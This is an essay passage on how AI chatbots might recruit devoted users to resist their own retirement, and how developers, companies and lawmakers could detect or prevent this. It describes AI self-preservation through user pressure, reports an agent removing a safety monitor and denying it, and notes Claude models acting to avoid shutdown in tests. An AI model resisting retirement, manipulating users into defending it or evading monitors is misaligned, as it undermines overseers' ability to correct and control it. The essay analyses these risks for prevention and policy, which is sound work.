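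A text under an AI's name can disclose the AI's stake without revealing a person's role in it. In *The Janus Problem*, Damon replies to Birch's manifesto "as the kind of entity the paper is partly about". This makes the AI's stake plain from the start, so the essay passes the disclosure test for the AI. But a reader still can't tell whether a person chose the topic, the argument or the conclusion, and someone could hide behind an AI author as easily as an AI could work through a human one.

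### Warning signs

Investigators will rarely have a complete chat history, so they will usually have to look for less direct signs. Every sign in this table can have an innocent cause.

| Level | Warning sign | How to measure it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Suggests, unasked, that users oppose its retirement | Count such suggestions in simulated conversations, and compare them with advice about other complaints | It tells everyone with a grievance to write to the company |
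| Individual user | Gives up friends, money or sleep for the cause, and lets the AI write for her | Repeated voluntary surveys, and comparison of her posts with her earlier writing | Illness, a disability or a second language makes writing hard |
| Group | Similar messages appear at once from people with no visible ties | Compare wording and timing, and trace who had contact with whom | A shared template, or one popular model's usual style |
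| Institution | Officials keep postponing the withdrawal of a particular model | Compare delays for models with similar safety records, and check who drafted the advice | Replacing that model really is slow and costly |

Tests of a model must compare how it responds to its own retirement with how it responds to other complaints. Suppose a chatbot proposes a letter to the company in 30% of conversations about its own retirement. That rate is not alarming if the chatbot also proposes one in 32% of conversations about a broken dishwasher. If it did so in only 5% of the dishwasher conversations, the difference would need explaining. Repeating the test with a rival chatbot's name would then help to show whether the model favours itself.

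For individual users, a change in social contact is more informative than the amount of it. Someone who has had few friends for 20 years and now talks to a chatbot every night has not necessarily lost any relationships because of it. It is more worrying if she stops seeing her sister in the month after the chatbot first mentions its retirement, though the sister may have moved away. Relatives would often notice such a change before a company could.

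Identical wording was once a fair sign that somebody had organised a batch of letters. Chatbots have made it less useful, because unconnected people who ask the same model for help may get similar phrases, and a model could hide a campaign by giving every user a different letter. The way a group treats doubters may be a better sign. An observer could record how often members post serious objections, whether moderators remove them, and whether the people who posted them are still active a month later. Moderators have good reason to remove some hostile posts if strangers constantly ridicule the group, so the observer would need to separate objections from insults.

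At an institution, the most telling evidence of recruitment might be a disagreement between documents. If engineers' notes describe replacing a model as easy, but a briefing written with that model's help describes it as risky, someone should ask who first raised the risks and on what basis. But the engineers may have been careless, and the model may have spotted a real problem.

Several signs together are stronger evidence of recruitment than any one, provided they don't share a cause. If a company announces a model's retirement two weeks ahead, the announcement itself may produce grieving users, similar letters and nervous officials, even if the model did nothing to encourage them.

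### Why searching for recruits goes wrong

A developer could train a detector on such signs and run it over every account. Suppose that it has a million accounts and an AI has recruited the owners of 0.1% of them. The detector catches 95% of the recruits and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (All three percentages are invented, and the detector is probably better than anyone could build at present.)

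| | Recruited | Not recruited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged accounts, or about 9%, belong to recruits. The rest are false alarms, which outnumber the recruits because there are 999 other users for each recruit.

Catching every recruit would hardly help, since only about 9% of flagged accounts would still belong to recruits. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users instead of 1%, about 49% of flagged accounts would belong to recruits. But if recruits made up only 0.01% of users, less than 1% of the accounts flagged by the original detector would belong to them.

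A second check can help. If it were as accurate as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, about 90% of the accounts flagged by both would be true cases. But their mistakes would probably be related. For example, both checks could wrongly flag a woman who runs a campaign, posts at midnight and uses a chatbot to polish her English.

Her case also shows that the 9,990 people are likely to be those who sign petitions, organise others and argue for AI rights, which is even worse than flagging users at random. During the fight over GPT-4o, OpenAI would have held a list that included people who were complaining about it to state attorneys general. Some of them had also told the model about their illnesses and marriages.

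The US Supreme Court recognised the danger of lists like this in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), when it ruled that Alabama could not force a civil rights organisation to hand over its members' names, because exposure could frighten people out of joining. The ruling restrains governments, not companies, and a company already holds its users' conversations. But campaigners who expected the company to search those conversations for disloyalty could be frightened in much the same way. They might also move to private tools, where nobody could study what the chatbots were telling them.

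A 9% chance that an AI has recruited someone is far too weak a reason to suspend her account, warn her employer or ignore her letter to a legislator. Even if the detector were right, she would have done nothing wrong by writing the letter. Threats and violence do justify a response, but investigators can act on those without asking where the idea came from.

The same detector could be useful for checking models, because that doesn't require anyone's name. If *p* is the share of recruited users, the share that the detector flags is:

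flagged share = 0.95*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)

A flagged share of 1.094% therefore implies that *p* is 0.1%. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the developer would see more flags and conclude that *p* was about 0.2%, twice the real figure.

Comparing two versions of a model largely avoids the problem. A developer could randomly assign users to an old version and a new one, then count flags in each group without keeping the names. If the detector flagged 1.1% of the old version's users and 1.6% of the new version's, and made false alarms at the same rate in both groups, the new version would have recruited about five more people in every thousand. The false alarm rates could differ if the new version encouraged people to write in a style that the detector mistook for recruitment. The developer would then need to read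 a sample of the conversations, with the users' consent, to find out what the model had told them.

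## Safeguards in models, products and law

A developer that finds its new model recruiting more users as defenders than the old one did can retrain or withdraw the model, or change the product around it. Legislators can restrict what companies sell. These measures interrupt different steps in the formation of a faction, and some of them could make users angrier.

### Rules for the model

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should behave and use these documents in training. If this training works, the first premise fails because the model has no aim of surviving, and the third fails because the model doesn't draw users into a cause of its own.

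OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) barred models from pursuing goals such as self-preservation and evading shutdown, and from steering users toward any agenda of their own, including by leaving out relevant facts. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

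*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, describes a new rule in OpenAI's Model Spec that no user or outside developer can override. GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and must not obstruct them directly or indirectly. The rule also covers people's control of future models. If GPT disagrees with a decision, it should raise the concern through a legitimate channel. The August version of the Model Spec already prohibited models from aiming to escape shutdown, but had no separate section on cooperating with it.

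The word "indirectly" may matter most here, since a chatbot that gets its users to protest is obstructing its developer through other people. But a user may want to protest against GPT's retirement for her own reasons, and supporting people's agency is another of the Spec's five main values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. GPT can help her think about it, but she decides whether to send it. By the same reasoning, GPT should probably draft a petition if a user who opposes its retirement asks for one, and perhaps mention the company's reasons, but it should not suggest the petition to her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. An example with a user who is grieving over the model she is talking to would be a useful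 addition.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) puts human oversight above broader ethical principles for the current period of AI development, because flawed training could give Claude bad values or mistaken views. If Anthropic asks Claude to stop, Claude should comply and openly state any disagreement. This holds even if Claude is confident in its reasoning, or someone has tried to convince it that harmful behaviour is justified. Devoted users might spend months telling a model that it deserves to survive, so a commitment to oversight that the model would abandon when given a good argument would offer little protection.

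Both companies also try to limit emotional reliance. Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. An example in OpenAI's 2025 rules describes a user who is thinking of dropping all her friends because they never understand her. The rules forbid a reply in which the chatbot agrees that people let her down and invites her to focus on what she has with it. Under the 2026 version, GPT should encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's goals, and should not replace them. Besides reducing loneliness, this could make it harder to recruit people into a loyal faction, since friends outside a movement are often the ones who talk people out of it.

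Rules like these can have side effects. Askell and colleagues worry that training Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might teach it that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Similarly, training a model to say it doesn't mind being retired might teach it to hide any objection it still has.

### Testing whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives several reasons. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models, and training can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week before the new version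 of the Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average and GPT-4.1 scored 79%, but GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation. The averages don't show which model was safer because the companies' rules differ, and both models are now old.

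A high average score is also poor evidence about rare failures. Suppose a model urges users to resist its retirement in one of every 10,000 conversations about it. A test of 1,000 such conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no cases. But if 100,000 users each had one such conversation a day during a 15-day notice period, the model would urge resistance about 150 times. Testers therefore need very large samples, or conversations designed to make the failure more likely.

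After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's personality, even when user trials looked good. This addresses the mistake it had made, but it requires managers to withhold a model that customers like. OpenAI also proposed an early trial phase for volunteers, who may be unusually enthusiastic and so could be worse than other users at noticing flattery.

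Anthropic uses a graded scale in its research on how chatbots can distort people's beliefs and choices. Giving accurate information with appropriate humility is best, validating questionable beliefs is worse, and confirming delusions is worse still. Such a scale can reveal a gradual decline between versions that a pass-or-fail test would miss. But testers would still have to look separately for attempts to recruit users, because how much a model flatters people may not show whether it would ask them for help.

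### Manipulation in safety frameworks

AI companies also have frameworks for capabilities that could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold for this risk covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale.

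This category fits a human sponsor fairly well but fits selection badly, because a chatbot with ordinary powers of persuasion could acquire many devoted users without anyone misusing it. The framework deals separately with models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down. Neither category fully covers a model that did this by winning over users, so evaluators would need to test for both risks at once.

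In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI committed not to let its models be used for manipulation at scale or to erode participation in civic life. In March 2026, it still described the framework as covering dangerous capabilities and the Spec as covering behaviour.

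There is a reasonable case for this division. Against the debaters, most of the AI's advantage came from producing relevant claims quickly, and a company can hardly remove that ability without making the model less useful. Whether the model uses the ability to protect itself is a matter of behaviour. But a tracked capability can delay a release, while a rule in the Spec is a goal that OpenAI admits its models sometimes fail to meet.

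### Changing the product

If training for users' immediate approval produces a model that people will defend, a developer could instead reward answers that benefit users in the long run. Knox and colleagues give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Giving her one would satisfy her craving but make it harder for her to quit. OpenAI says it intends to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent on its products that doesn't benefit them.

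Measuring long-term benefit is harder than counting thumbs-up ratings. A company could ask people a month later whether a conversation had helped, but few might answer, and users who are happily attached to the AI would probably say yes regardless. A better survey would ask separately whether users enjoy the chats and whether they feel they need them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to want the AI more while liking it less, which a single satisfaction score could hide.

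Companies can also remove features that exploit attachment, such as pleas not to leave. They may lose little by doing so, because those pleas made many people want to quit the app. Knox and colleagues suggest designing an ending into some relationships. Certain Tamagotchis, the electronic pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left instead of dying if a child cared for them well. A chatbot built to help someone through a divorce could similarly end the relationship happily after six months. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that users who have bonded with a companion might object strongly to such an ending, so the company should at least disclose it at the start.

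Another option is to let users take their records to a competitor. Wu cites research suggesting that people become locked into a service when they can't move their data. A user who can move her companion has less need to save a particular model, though the copy may not feel the same. But the company may then lose her as a customer.

Sending sensitive conversations to another model interrupts attachment when it may be forming. The replacement needs to be better at those conversations, and OpenAI has some evidence that newer versions were. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update, developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts, made replies that fell short of OpenAI's own standards 65–80% less common.

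The way OpenAI introduced the switching helps to explain the resentment. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley said that ChatGPT switched models message by message and would name the active model "when asked". A user therefore had to suspect a change before she could confirm it. Her AI companion might also sound unfamiliar just after she had told it something painful. A visible notice explaining each switch would have removed the secrecy, though some users might still have felt that OpenAI was treating them as ill.

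### How to retire a model

Software companies have long had to withdraw interfaces that other people's programs depend on. Studies cited by Wu recommend marking an interface as deprecated before removing it, warning developers in good time and telling them what to use instead. The same steps would help people who use a chatbot for work, but they would help users of companion chatbots less, because what a user has built up with one model may not carry over to another that can do the same tasks.

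Longer notice before a model is retired gives people time to adapt, but it also gives a campaign to save the model time to organise, and it leaves the model running. That is acceptable when a company is retiring a model because few people use it, but a dangerous model may have to be shut down the same day. A developer therefore needs a separate emergency procedure, with criteria published in advance. Otherwise, users may suspect that "safety" is an excuse for saving money. An outside body could check the evidence afterwards without delaying the shutdown.

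Anthropic made the most detailed commitments on retiring models in November 2025. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, with rare exceptions. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences it had about future models, but did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published guidance for those users. One reason it gave for the commitments was that Claude models facing replacement in tests had taken misaligned actions to avoid shutdown.

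The company went further with Claude Opus 3 in early 2026. It gave the retired model a blog and kept it available to paying subscribers, but did not promise to do this for other models.

Keeping the weights makes a retirement reversible, so users and perhaps models have less reason to treat it as a death. It also costs little compared with running the model. But it lets campaigners keep pushing for the model's return indefinitely, since the company could always bring it back. A promise to preserve a model also has to specify the version. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to add the improvements from ChatGPT's current GPT-4o to a fixed, dated version for developers. Wu found that it still hadn't released one matching the later model, so developers who kept access to GPT-4o could not choose the version that many users missed.

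### Fairness or reward for pressure?

People often accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. In an experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), an experimenter set students a work target. Students who could give their opinion beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who could speak only after the target was fixed still thought it fairer than those who had no say. A work target matters much less than losing an AI companion of two years, but the result suggests that a company can reduce anger by listening to users even when it won't change its decision. The Keep4o campaign's many demands for an explanation also suggest that users care about the process.

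The opposing argument is that concessions encourage more pressure. After OpenAI reversed its first removal of GPT-4o, users had good reason to think that another campaign might work. They might have campaigned a second time anyway, because they stood to lose the same model and had had months to find one another. When the second campaign failed, they may also have concluded that pressure does not work.

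A company can avoid much of the conflict by setting its procedure for retiring models before anyone protests. If every model gets three months' notice, a public explanation and preserved weights, users gain nothing by threatening to cancel their subscriptions. Giving an extra three months only to the most loudly defended model would teach campaigners for the next one that protest works. Companies still need to correct real mistakes, such as removing a model without notice. They can do so by changing the rule for all models and explaining why, though outsiders may still see the change as a victory for the protesters.

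Models might also learn from these decisions, since developers train later models on text about how companies treated earlier ones. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished draft written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, argues that retirements damage the relationship between models and their developers. Starlight reports that older Claude models were strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones much less so, and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship in ways that harm them.

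The same trend could mean that Anthropic's training has succeeded or that newer models have learned which answers people want. Models' statements about retirement can't show which explanation is right. If models can learn to distrust developers from harsh retirements, they might also learn from generous ones that expressing reluctance brings rewards. The blog that Opus 3 asked for was a small, public reward.

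Researchers could compare these effects directly by training copies of a model on fictional accounts of models being retired, varying whether the company treats every model alike, rewards those that object, or ignores them all. They would see which copies resist replacement and whether any ask users for help. Until someone does this, it seems prudent to interview models and keep their weights, but not to delay any model's retirement because it or its users objected.

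### What the law covers

Most of the relevant laws protect individual users. The table gives the date each took effect, or its stage if it was a draft.

| Measure | Status | Main provision | Effect on a faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban in force since February 2025 | Bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | Possible, if the harm is serious enough |
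| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Safeguards against self-harm, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human | Little |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Safeguards against suicide, and extra protection for minors | Little |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft published December 2025 | Bars services designed to replace social contact or create addiction | Indirect, by limiting attachment |
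| Idaho and Utah personhood laws | Enacted 2022 and 2024 | Deny legal personhood to AI | Blocks one goal, but not recruitment |

The European ban comes closest to covering recruitment, because it applies to techniques that distort the behaviour of a group as well as an individual. It applies even if the company did not intend the distortion. But the technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that openly asked users to sign a petition would probably not meet these conditions, but one that lied to thousands of people to keep a dangerous model running might. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

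New York requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California requires similar reminders for users the company knows to be minors, and these must also suggest taking a break. For other users, California requires a clear notice if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human. These reminders are easy to provide, but attached users mostly know they are talking to an AI, and Chen and colleagues found that an AI persuaded people just as well when it disclosed that it was one. California also lets people sue if a violation injures them, which may give companies a stronger reason to be careful than the reminders do.

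China's draft regulated product design more closely, requiring a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and a warning to users before a service is taken offline. These provisions could reduce attachment and make a sudden loss less likely. But a government that decides what companions may say could also use them to promote its own views, and these rules would not protect against that.

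Laws that deny AI legal personhood prevent an AI from owning property or going to court in its own name to challenge its deletion. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would deny personhood, declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from serving as company directors. None of this stops a human from suing, lobbying or organising on an AI's behalf. If a legislature declares the scientific question of sentience settled, it may even give campaigners a new grievance. A narrower law could deny personhood without taking a position on consciousness.

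Sponsors face a weaker check in the United States. Federal law makes professional lobbyists register, but it does not generally require a company to report what it spends urging the public to contact Congress. A company could therefore have its chatbot encourage users to oppose a bill without reporting the campaign as lobbying. A disclosure rule could require the company to tell users and legislators that it had prompted the messages. People would still be free to send them, and no one would have to decide whether the chatbot had manipulated each user.
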